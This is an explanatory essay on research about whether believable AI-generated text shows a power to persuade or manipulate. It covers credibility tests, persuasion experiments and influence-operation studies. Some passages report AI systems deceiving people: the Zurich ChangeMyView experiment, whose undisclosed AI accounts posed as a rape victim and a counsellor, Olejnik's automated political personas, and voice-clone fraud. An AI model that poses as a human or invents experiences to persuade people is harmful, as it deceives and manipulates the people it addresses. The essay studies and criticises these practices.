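# Believable Text and Persuasion: Why Plausible AI Content Does Not by Itself Show the Power to Manipulate

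## What separates believable text, persuasion and manipulation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write news stories, comments and social media posts that readers think a person wrote. People worry that governments, campaigns and criminals will use these models in influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape what a public believes, discusses or does, often with the source hidden. In a common argument for this worry, a researcher asks a model for propaganda, shows it to readers, finds that most of them think it is genuine, and concludes that the model can manipulate the public.

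Believable text does not by itself show a power to manipulate, because manipulation is a particular kind of effect on the reader, and thinking a text genuine is only a judgement about the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for human writing 77% of the time. It also finds only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or effective compared with what people write. These findings are compatible because they concern different things. They also do not show that AI cannot persuade. The report cites many laboratory experiments in which it does, often at least as well as non-expert people.

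People made a similar mistake about the mass media after the First World War. Krugman (1965), a market researcher, recalled that people then assumed "exposure equaled persuasion", and so treated media content as the thing to study or censor. By the 1960s, researchers had come to think that the mass media had limited power.

### The terms

Believability is the degree to which readers think a text is genuine, accurate or written by a person. Readers can make one of these judgements without the others. For example, someone may know that a chatbot wrote a paragraph and still think it is accurate. Rated persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a text is. It is also a judgement about the text, and researchers can collect it with just a questionnaire.

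Persuasion requires more than believable text. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines it as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person keeps "some measure of freedom". *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) starts its review of the political research from this definition. The definition requires success, so a brilliant post that nobody reads does not count as persuasion. It concerns a mental state, so a message can persuade someone who then does not act on it. The condition about freedom excludes threats and force.

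A persuasive effect is the change in belief, attitude or behaviour that a message causes. People's answers can also change because news breaks, they think harder the second time, or they guess what the researcher hopes to hear. To account for this, researchers add a control group that gets no persuasive message. (An active control group gets a similar task on an unrelated subject, such as watching a video.) Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the message. Suppose, with invented figures, that support for a policy rises from 40% to 46% among people who read a message, and from 40% to 42% in the control group. The effect is 4 percentage points, because 2 points of the 6-point rise would have happened without the message.

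A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 44% is a rise of 4 percentage points, or 10 percent. Researchers also use percentage points for positions on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of 10 points on such a scale doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because everybody may have moved by 10 points, or one person in ten may have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move.

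Different studies also use different scales. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, makes the effects comparable. When the spread is bell-shaped, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A shift of 5 on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and so is a shift of 0.2 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.

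Influence counts as manipulation because of its method, whatever the size of its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the subset of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, while coercion, which takes options away, falls outside it. On this account a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even if it fails, which is why tests of manipulation count attempts separately from successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. Hard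 cases include a true story that someone tells because it will frighten the listener.

A large effect therefore does not prove manipulation. As an example of arguably beneficial persuasion, the report cites an experiment with 2,190 participants in which conversations with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. So believable propaganda is not enough to show manipulation, because people can believe a text without changing because of it, and can change without having been manipulated.

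### The chain from text to outcome

Several things must happen before a model's output can change a public outcome, such as a vote or a boycott. Someone must produce the text, it must reach a member of the intended audience (exposure), and that person must pay attention to it. The person's attitude must then change, the change must last, and the person must act on it. Finally, enough people must act to change the outcome.

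The psychologist William McGuire drew up a longer version. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, counts thirteen steps in it, from exposure through liking and comprehension to a decision to act. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* groups the steps into a reception stage, where people meet and understand the message, and a yielding stage, where they change and act. Planners of public health campaigns have used the model to keep their expectations modest. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains that a campaign loses some of its audience at every stage, so it needs a great deal of exposure to produce a measurable effect across a population.

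Political scientists mostly know the idea from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's account, people must receive a message, by encountering and understanding it, before they can accept or reject it. *The RAS Model*, which tests the theory, counts this clear separation between the two steps among Zaller's main contributions. Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* quotes Zaller's axiom for each step. The reception axiom holds that the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. The resistance axiom holds that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict.

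Together, the axioms imply that people who follow politics closely will probably receive a propagandist's message but will also see whose side it serves. Those who would accept it more readily are the least likely to come across it or take it in.

The last step in the model is sampling. People answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. A survey taken a minute after a message therefore probably measures its effect at its strongest. Even a stable survey answer may not matter much. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thought the core model sound after twenty years, but conceded that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Later research had found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions when a pollster asks, then give those positions little weight when they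 vote.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied Zaller's two steps to AI. They argue that almost all earlier studies had measured only acceptance. In these studies, the experimenter puts the message in front of participants, so the results don't show whether people would look at it otherwise.

Since people drop out at each step, the chain works as a product:

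people who still hold the new view = accounts targeted × share who see the post × share of those who read it × share of readers who change their view × share of changes that last

Here is an example in which every figure is invented. An operation targets 1,000,000 accounts.

| Step | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts targeted | | 1,000,000 |
| See the post | 1% | 10,000 |
| Read it | half | 5,000 |
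| Change their view | 2 in 100 | 100 |
| Still hold the new view months later | 15% | 15 |

Fifteen people remain, and it is unclear whether any of them will act. They would be too few to affect a national election, but might be enough to change the result of a parish council election.

Suppose the operation switches to a better model, and in a test the share of readers who think the text genuine rises from 60% to 90%. Believability is not a factor in the product, so the final count need not change. The share who see the post depends on followers and on how the platform ranks posts, and the share who read it depends largely on whether the subject interests them. Believability can help only by raising one of the rates. Assume, in the operation's favour, that only readers who think the text genuine can change their view, and that they do so at the same rate as before. The share of readers who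 change their view then rises from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100, and the final count rises from 15 to about 22. Raising exposure from 1% to 10%, with the old model and all else equal, would take the count to 150.

The product is a simplification. Readers may share a post, which exposes a new audience to it, and some people see many posts from the same operation. The rates also depend on who is left at each step. If the people who stop to read a partisan post mostly agree with it already, a conversion rate from an experiment on ordinary volunteers will be too high for them. The 2 in 100 has to be the rate among people who would actually have read the post.

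### Why believability is neither sufficient nor necessary

A believable text may fail to persuade. A reader may already agree with it, may find it credible but not care about the subject, or may never see it. Druckman describes a study of arguments about a publicly funded casino in which participants had already heard the economic case and formed firm opinions in favour. Hearing the case again had no effect, and they rejected the opposing arguments. Researchers still disagree about how much prior opinions protect people from persuasion in general, since other experiments have changed opinions on gun control and the death penalty regardless of how strongly participants felt.

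A standard model of attitudes, which Druckman also uses, makes the gap between belief and attitude easier to see. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ (vᵢ × wᵢ)

Here vᵢ is how good or bad the thing looks on one consideration, wᵢ is how much that consideration counts, and the weights add up to 1. Druckman's example is a housing development that would help the economy and harm the environment. In an invented case, a resident scores it +3 on the economy and −4 on the environment and weighs the two equally, so their attitude is −0.5, mildly against. An article about environmental damage the resident already knew of can be completely believable and change none of these numbers. A leaflet that focuses on jobs might shift the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. The attitude is then +0.9, mildly in favour, though the resident has learned no new fact. Believing a text and changing an attitude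 can therefore each happen without the other.

A text does not have to pass as human to persuade, either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants assigned the same policy read the same message, but some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of those with the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points and a plausible range from about 1.7 points worse to 2 points better. The 9.74 points is only a before-and-after change, since everyone in the study read a message,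 but this does not affect the comparison between labels. Chen and colleagues found much the same in conversation. Their chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and whether it called itself a human or an AI made a difference of 0.00 points on a five-point scale right after the conversation.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experiments, describes some evidence on the other side. In one experiment, people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human one. In another, people preferred vaccine messages from health authorities to messages with an AI label. But both experiments recorded people's judgements of the messages rather than measuring changes in the readers. The study by Gallegos and colleagues has limits too. It used issues on which few people hold firm views and messages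 full of evidence and expert opinion, which may depend less on the author than a personal story would. Older participants did respond somewhat less to the AI label than to the human one. Every participant also had the message in front of them, so the experiment could not have detected whether an AI label might make people scroll past a message in a social media feed.

These experiments show that a text can persuade without passing as human. They don't show that believability is unnecessary, because readers who knew that an AI had written the message judged it about as accurate as other readers did. How well an argument works on someone who thinks its claims are false remains open.

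Believability matters a great deal in uses that depend on a false identity. When a criminal clones a relative's voice and asks for money, the victim pays because they think they know the caller, not because they have weighed an argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In this kind of fraud, acceptance depends almost entirely on believability. A political operation can have the same weakness if its accounts pose as local voters or its website as an independent newspaper. Readers who recognise the deception have a reason to discount everything it publishes, and a platform that detects it can remove the accounts, which ends their exposure. Evaluators of such an operation have good reason to test believability,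 provided they also specify which rate it should raise and check whether that rate rose.

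## Testing whether readers believe the text

Researchers usually test believability by asking readers whether a person or a machine wrote the text, how credible it is, or whether its claims are true. The same text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so a claim that people "can't tell" AI propaganda from human-written propaganda is hard to interpret without knowing which question the readers answered.

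### Telling machine text from human text

Researchers test whether readers recognise machine text by mixing texts by people and by a model on the same subjects, hiding who wrote each one, and asking readers to sort them. The score is the share of texts sorted correctly. If half the texts come from a model, guessing gives 50% on average. If four in five do, a reader can score 80% by answering "machine" every time, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of machine texts.

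In *Perceived Persuasiveness of AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Texts*, a master's thesis about young adults in Ukraine, Tuzko (2026) gave 123 people four unlabelled texts each. Excluding "unsure" answers, 52% of their judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote the text were correct. The study collected 492 evaluations, and that many coin tosses would typically give a result between about 46% and 54%, so there is no sign that these readers could tell the difference.

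Readers can also score below chance when they try to tell AI text from human text. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, cites a test of election disinformation from 13 models in which people were right only 42% of the time. If half of the texts came from models, guessing would have scored about 50%. People who are reliably wrong have noticed a real difference and misread it, perhaps by taking smooth prose as a sign of a human author.

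Practice and tools can help readers recognize generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its early language model GPT-2, describes an experiment in which a program that highlights improbable words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. In another experiment, paid online workers scored at about chance, while university students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better. Whether people can tell therefore depends on who they are, how they have prepared, and which model wrote the text. Later models make fewer of the mistakes that helped readers recognize GPT-2's output.

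Passing this test shows only that a text resembles the human texts it was compared with. If those were dull and unconvincing, a text could pass by imitating them and still not persuade anyone.

### Rating credibility

In a credibility test, readers rate a text as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. Researchers then report the average rating, or the share of readers who chose one of the top two answers. Nobody knows how credible a given text ought to seem, so the test has no useful chance level and needs a comparison. This is usually a genuine article on the same subject, which other readers, assigned at random, rate in the same way.

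OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. About one reader in six doubted even the real articles, so the 72%, though impressive alone, has to be read against that baseline.

The result also depends on which texts the researchers compare. The University of Oslo's *AI makes fake news more credible*, an article about the work of the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad and the university's NxtGenFake project, reports that readers often find fake news by AI more credible than fake news by people. Bashardoust and colleagues found that readers rated human-written fake news as slightly more credible, and that about 12% were willing to share either kind, according to The Decoder's *Users can't tell the difference between AI-generated and human fake news*. Both results can be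 right, because each compares one batch of machine texts with one batch of human texts, and a different model or a better human hoaxer could reverse the order. In both cases the researchers measured readers' impressions of particular texts, while the Oslo headline makes a much larger claim about the general effect of AI on fake news.

In Tuzko's thesis, readers found texts less credible and persuasive when they believed a machine had written them, whether or not they were right. Who had actually written the text made no difference to these ratings. Suspecting AI may make people rate a text lower, but because the readers judged authorship for themselves, it is equally possible that people attribute texts they already dislike to AI. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning authorship labels at random, and found that an AI label barely changed how far a message moved opinions.

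### Judging whether a claim is true

A truth test mixes true and false items and asks readers which are which. Readers can err by believing a false item or rejecting a true one. A good study reports both errors, because a reader who calls everything fake will catch every false item but also reject every true one.

*Have LLMs reopened the Pandora's box of AI-generated fake news?* describes a university competition in which 110 people used language models to write 252 fake stories and 84 others tried to detect fakes. People and models both caught about 60% of the fake stories, but models were about 68% better than people at recognising real news. Since no model can recognise more than 100% of real news, people recognised at most about 60% of it. Someone who labelled 60% of all stories fake at random would also catch about 60% of the fakes, so some of the readers' success may have come from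 general suspicion rather than skill.

In an earlier experiment, nearly 700 people judged 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, 5G and evolution. They found tweets by GPT-3 more convincing than tweets by people, even when the content was false, according to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Makes Spotting Fake News Impossible for Most People*.

Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring persuasion, because readers judge a claim about the world and not just the text. But it doesn't show whether the text changed their beliefs, since someone who marks a false tweet about vaccines as true may have believed the claim for years. To measure the tweet's effect, a researcher needs a control group that judges the same claim without seeing the tweet.

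### OpenAI's credibility scores for GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, while it and its partners studied how people might misuse the model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain measured how credible people found its news stories. In the main round, three versions of GPT-2 each generated continuations of the opening sentence of a New York Times report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. A simple program removed things like stray advertisements from the stories. For each version, 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, using a scale from 1 to 4 for each quality. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

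| Version of GPT-2 (parameters) | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

Readers rated each story from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was. The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12, and subtracting 2 puts the total on a scale from 1 to 10. A reader who found a story somewhat believable, somewhat accurate and somewhat clear gave it 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7. The largest model's stories averaged slightly less, at 6.91, which does not mean that 69% of people were fooled.

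Nobody in this round rated the original article, so the scores compare versions of GPT-2 with each other but not with human writing. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said that the small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version made it more inclined to publish the largest one. This makes sense if models that write more credible text can do more harm, which the survey did not test.

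The readers' explanations are perhaps more interesting than the scores. Some noticed glaring errors, such as a claim that the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that many explained inaccuracies away because the story seemed plausible overall. Kreps and McCain likewise write in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that readers spotted mistakes in grammar and fact and still concluded that the stories were authentic. Several suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the story had no human author. Nobody had asked them about that, though, and in 2019 it wouldn't have occurred to many people.

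### Credible stories that left policy views alone

The academic version of this work, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), also measured opinions. In it, Kreps, McCain and Brundage report three experiments, the last of which compared the three sizes of GPT-2. They conclude that people largely cannot tell AI text from human text, and that reading AI text "does little to change individuals' policy views".

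In the first experiment, about 1,500 people, in groups of 100 or 125, read either the New York Times story about the ship or a GPT-2 version of it. In an early account of the results, readers found selected stories from the smallest of the three models credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article, and one story from the middle-sized model scored higher than the article.

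In the questionnaires printed in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, readers rated how credible the story was but did not judge who wrote it. The researchers therefore showed that readers rated the texts alike, and inferred that readers could not tell them apart. Each GPT-2 story also opened with one or two genuine sentences from the newspaper, which presumably made it more believable. With 100 readers per story, a gap of about 12 percentage points can arise by chance, so texts with "statistically similar" ratings may still differ in credibility.

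The second experiment examined partisanship. Participants read a story about a caravan of migrants heading for the US border, either from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, or in GPT-2's continuation of one of those stories. Some of the GPT-2 stories carried a warning that they might be false. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to find the stories credible, and more willing to doubt a GPT-2 story with a warning. College graduates and people who read news online every day were also harder to convince. The average credibility score can therefore depend on who is in the sample, and both experiments used online workers who were more Democratic and better educated than the country as a whole.

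The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted more or less immigration and whether they supported a longer border wall. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, regardless of which story they had read or how credible they found it.

This is good evidence that readers can find a text credible without being persuaded by it, but weak evidence that AI text cannot persuade. GPT-2 had been asked only to continue news reports, not to argue for anything, and its version of the Associated Press story changed the subject to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine. Most Americans had also long since picked a side on the wall. A message that argues for a position on a less familiar question would be a much fairer test of persuasion.

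Credibility also depends on the subject. Few Americans could check a story about a North Korean cargo ship against their own experience. Tuzko's Ukrainian readers were mostly poor at spotting AI, but their most effective clue was that a text seemed detached from the realities of the war they were living through. A model that writes believably about a remote subject may therefore be less convincing when its readers know the subject first-hand.

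Selecting which outputs to test can change a score just as much. In the early rounds, Kreps and McCain chose the best two or three of 25 outputs, dropping stories with grammatical mistakes, factual errors or sudden changes of subject. The later round used randomly chosen stories. The first method suits a test of an operator whose editor publishes only the good stories, and the second suits a test of an automatic account that publishes everything. Selection also mattered when Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested agreement with propaganda in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* Of 18 articles by GPT-3, two failed to make the intended argument, and without them the AI articles no longer did significantly worse than real propaganda. Evaluators should report how many outputs were discarded, because otherwise a model that writes one good article in 25 could score as well as one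 that writes 24.

### Extremist text and expert judges

In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) asked academic specialists to assess AI imitations of two kinds of extremist writing: forum posts by incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, and paragraphs from magazines of the terrorist group ISIS. Both have a vocabulary that outsiders struggle to copy. Specialists are much harder to fool than ordinary readers, who may be easy to fool about a subject they don't follow.

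The imitations received high credibility scores and confused leading experts. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) put an earlier result more strongly, writing that the specialists could not tell fake texts from genuine ones. However, people had helped produce the imitations. CREST's *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, an earlier report on this line of research, found that only a small minority of outputs seemed highly credible without editing, and that longer texts needed more correction.

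The survey measured whether specialists thought a text was authentic. Baele and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, presenting the findings as an evaluation of the threat from extremists who use language models for propaganda. The findings support part of that conclusion. They show that a distinctive way of writing no longer protects a community from imitation, and that even experts are poor at judging from the writing alone whether a document is authentic.

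The survey did not measure whether the text would recruit anyone. A specialist who thinks a paragraph could come from an ISIS magazine has compared it with other paragraphs from the magazine. A potential recruit does not make that comparison and responds, if at all, to what the text offers them. Even a perfect imitation would recruit only as many people as the genuine paragraph does, which could be close to zero. The specialists who judged the text were also among the people least likely to join ISIS.

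### Holding a persona

A fake account that is a retired conservative on Monday and a young socialist on Tuesday will not fool anyone for long. Olejnik tested whether small language models, which run on ordinary consumer hardware, can stay in character. Four of them wrote 11,520 replies to real discussions on Reddit while playing eight political personas. Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on three points, and the average gave its persona fidelity:

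persona fidelity = (style + tone + political stance) / 3

A reply that scored 5 for style, 4 for tone and 3 for stance would get 4.

Olejnik found that the choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the models answered a counterargument, they kept more firmly to their assigned ideology, and more of their replies were extreme. Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is feasible for small groups as well as large ones.

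This is plausible as a claim about what the models produce, but the scoring has a weakness. A model rated the replies, with no human raters, and it was a version of one of the four models that had written them. Rerunning the scoring under different settings changed the results very little, but this shows only that the ratings were consistent, and the model might have consistently scored the replies too high.

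The study offers no evidence about influence, and Olejnik says explicitly that it does not measure persuasion. Staying in character may not help a model persuade people. One persona was aggressive and condescending, and a model that plays it faithfully will insult people every time. The discussions came from a forum where people mark the reply that changed their view, so each already contained a successful human argument, but nobody tested whether the models' replies would have been as persuasive.

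### What the tests are good for

Believability tests are most useful to people deciding how to detect machine text. If moderators and readers score near 50%, a platform shouldn't rely on them to report AI accounts from the writing alone. Software does better but may still not be good enough. OpenAI's 2019 detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but the company thought a system in real use would probably need 99.9% or more.

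Because most posts come from people, even an accurate detector can flag more human posts than machine ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model wrote 1% of a million posts, and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy it would flag 9,990 machine posts and 990 human ones, an error rate that a team of moderators might be able to tolerate.

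People and detection software can also fail on different texts. *Release Strategies* describes a way of generating text that made it harder for people to detect but easier for software. The report therefore recommends combining software and human judgement with data about accounts, such as how many share an internet address and how fast they post. Such data remains useful even if the text is flawless. Olejnik adds that an account that never slips out of character may be detectable because it is too consistent.

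Belief tests are also useful for studying impersonation and fraud, which depend largely on deceiving the target. The test should match the real situation as closely as possible. A company worried about fake messages from its chief executive should show a mix of genuine and imitation messages to the staff who approve payments, then count both the fakes they accept and the genuine requests they refuse. It would learn little from having online volunteers rate the emails for credibility. A practical lesson of the extremist-text survey is that journalists can't authenticate a statement attributed to an armed group by its style alone.

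Finally, believability tests can help estimate what an operation costs. If readers rate unedited machine articles like human ones, an operator can publish with fewer writers, and the share of unusable outputs shows how much editing is left. A Russian propaganda site seems to have made this saving. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that, in an experiment with 880 Americans, the site's credibility ratings did not change significantly after it adopted AI. Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists could spend the time and money they save on fake accounts and news websites that look credible. Cheaper text would then matter mainly through the audience those accounts and websites reach.

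## Why ratings of persuasiveness do not replace measured change

The quickest way to judge whether a text will persuade people is to ask readers, experts or another language model how persuasive it is, or which of two texts is more persuasive. Many early claims about AI persuasion rest on such ratings. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one experiment in which readers rated vaccine messages by GPT-3 as more persuasive than official American ones, and another in which readers rated AI warnings about vaping above tweets by people. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that earlier studies of this kind had not conclusively shown that AI persuades, because they did not measure attitude change.

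Ratings are popular because they are cheap and fast. One person can rate twenty texts in a sitting, and the study needs no control group. A persuasion experiment needs new readers for each message, because reading one argument for a policy can affect how someone responds to the next. In a simple experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two messages' effects requires about 6,300 readers per message.

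The shortcut is only useful if the higher-rated text is usually also the more effective one.

### O'Keefe's case against ratings

In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both persuasiveness ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them. O'Keefe could not distinguish this result from chance, since 151 coin tosses would typically give between 42% and 58% heads. Even if the small advantage is real, a campaign that always ran its higher-rated message would choose the weaker one about four times in ten.

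Defenders of ratings replied that people who rate a message highly also tend to show more of the attitude or behaviour it recommends, and they could cite dozens of positive correlations. In 2019 O'Keefe answered that these correlations compare people with one another, but choosing a text requires comparing messages.

In an invented example, three people read message A and three others read message B. Each person rates the message they read, and the researcher measures how many points each reader's attitude moves.

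| Message | Ratings | Average rating | Points moved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |

Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and change is 0.83, but A has the higher average rating and moves people less. The correlation is high because, within each group, a reader who rates the message two points higher also moves two points more. It does not show that, at the same rating, a reader of B moves two points more than a reader of A. Someone who saw only the correlation would trust the ratings and publish A, the less persuasive message.

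O'Keefe found 35 studies in which the messages could be ranked both by rated persuasiveness and by measured effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, which is practically zero.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the reader more than the text. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, so the ratings predict quitting even if the advert affected neither of them. As support, O'Keefe cites studies in which people who had already had a vaccine or an HIV test rated messages recommending it more highly than people who hadn't. If this is right, ratings could help a campaign find people who are ready to change.

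### The defence of ratings

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. After correcting for imprecise measurement, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that ratings are valuable when planners are developing a campaign, and when the actual effect is hard or impossible to measure. They left open whether the ratings affect attitudes or attitudes affect the ratings, and whether the ratings are biased. O'Keefe's objection applies to the 0.41, which is a correlation between individuals.

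The communication researcher Joseph Cappella responded to O'Keefe's review by defending ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages*, which sets out a procedure for testing campaign messages, also finds ratings an acceptable substitute for actual effectiveness across a wide variety of messages. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, pointed to campaigns that had worked. A campaign's success is reassuring about the adverts it ran, but showing that ratings had picked the right ones would also require measuring the adverts it rejected.

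Defenders of ratings are probably right that ratings can detect large differences in persuasiveness. Raters will notice if a text is incoherent or argues for the wrong side, and such a text is unlikely to persuade many people. Ratings are much less useful for choosing among competent texts, which is mostly what current language models produce.

In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short public health messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and several scored significantly higher than a standard one. The researchers then gave different messages to different groups and asked how far people intended to follow the guidelines. Four messages raised intentions compared with no message. But across three studies, none of the four consistently did better than the standard message, which raters had thought weaker. One of the four, an appeal to reciprocity,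 seemed to have an advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

Questionnaires can still be useful if they ask readers about their own attitudes and intentions instead of how persuasive a message is. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another analysis by O'Keefe, of studies that compared two messages on people's reported attitudes or intentions and on their behaviour. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and the message that did better on intentions did so in 102 of 109 (94%). Readers seem to be fairly good at reporting their own opinions and intentions, but poor at judging how a message has affected them or will affect others.

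### Asking campaign professionals

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals judge persuasiveness better than ordinary readers do. The researchers collected 172 real messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources that included voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. To measure the messages' effects, they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions, which gave 67,215 observations.

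Next, 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations made 22,763 predictions about how well the messages had worked. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of these professionals were directly involved in developing messages. Another 63,442 predictions came from 21,247 members of the public.

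The professionals and the public both made predictions that were barely better than chance. The public expected much larger effects than the professionals did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and people who called themselves experts on an issue did no better.

The difficulty of the task may explain some of this failure. Each message had fewer than 400 observations, even counting the control group, so the measured effects were uncertain and a perfect forecaster would sometimes have seemed wrong. If most of the messages worked about equally well, there was also little difference to predict. Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics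 and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. Expert opinion can therefore be informative, but a strategist's verdict that a piece of AI propaganda would "definitely work" is weak evidence that it would.

### ChangeMyView, with raters and with real users

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The forum provides many human arguments to compare with a model's.

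In the 2024 system card for its o1 model (a system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests), OpenAI described a test in which models wrote arguments like those on the forum and contractors rated them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of the human ones. OpenAI classed political persuasion as a medium risk, based primarily on such ratings. Chen and colleagues object that the raters reported how persuasive the arguments seemed, and nobody measured whether attitudes changed, so the test could greatly overstate or understate the danger. A contractor who never held the opinion being challenged can rate the rebuttal highly without changing their mind. Anthropic's test from the same year asked people how far they supported a claim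 before and after they read an argument, so it at least measured changes in attitude.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI arguments on the forum itself, using accounts that posted AI replies without disclosing that an AI had written them. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users in changing posters' minds. If that result is taken at face value, the contractors had underestimated what the model could do by more than a standard deviation.

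The experiment had serious ethical faults. None of the people it targeted had agreed to take part, and the team told the moderators only on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had finished. The moderators told the public on 26 April. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, describes how the accounts adopted identities and how the team profiled users demographically without their consent. According to Linch, the identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

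The two percentiles are also hard to compare because the contractors ranked arguments against other arguments, while the forum result ranks the AI accounts against other users. Nobody randomly assigned posters to a human or an AI reply, so the accounts may have answered people who were easier to persuade. A delta is still the poster's own public report, and some posters may award one for a minor point out of politeness. The accounts also invented personal experience, which may have won deltas that an honest argument would not. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That is a fair point about malicious operators, but it means the result combines the effect of the model's arguments with the effect of its lies.

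People who post on ChangeMyView have also invited others to change their minds, which most people have not done. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued a position during ordinary use shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

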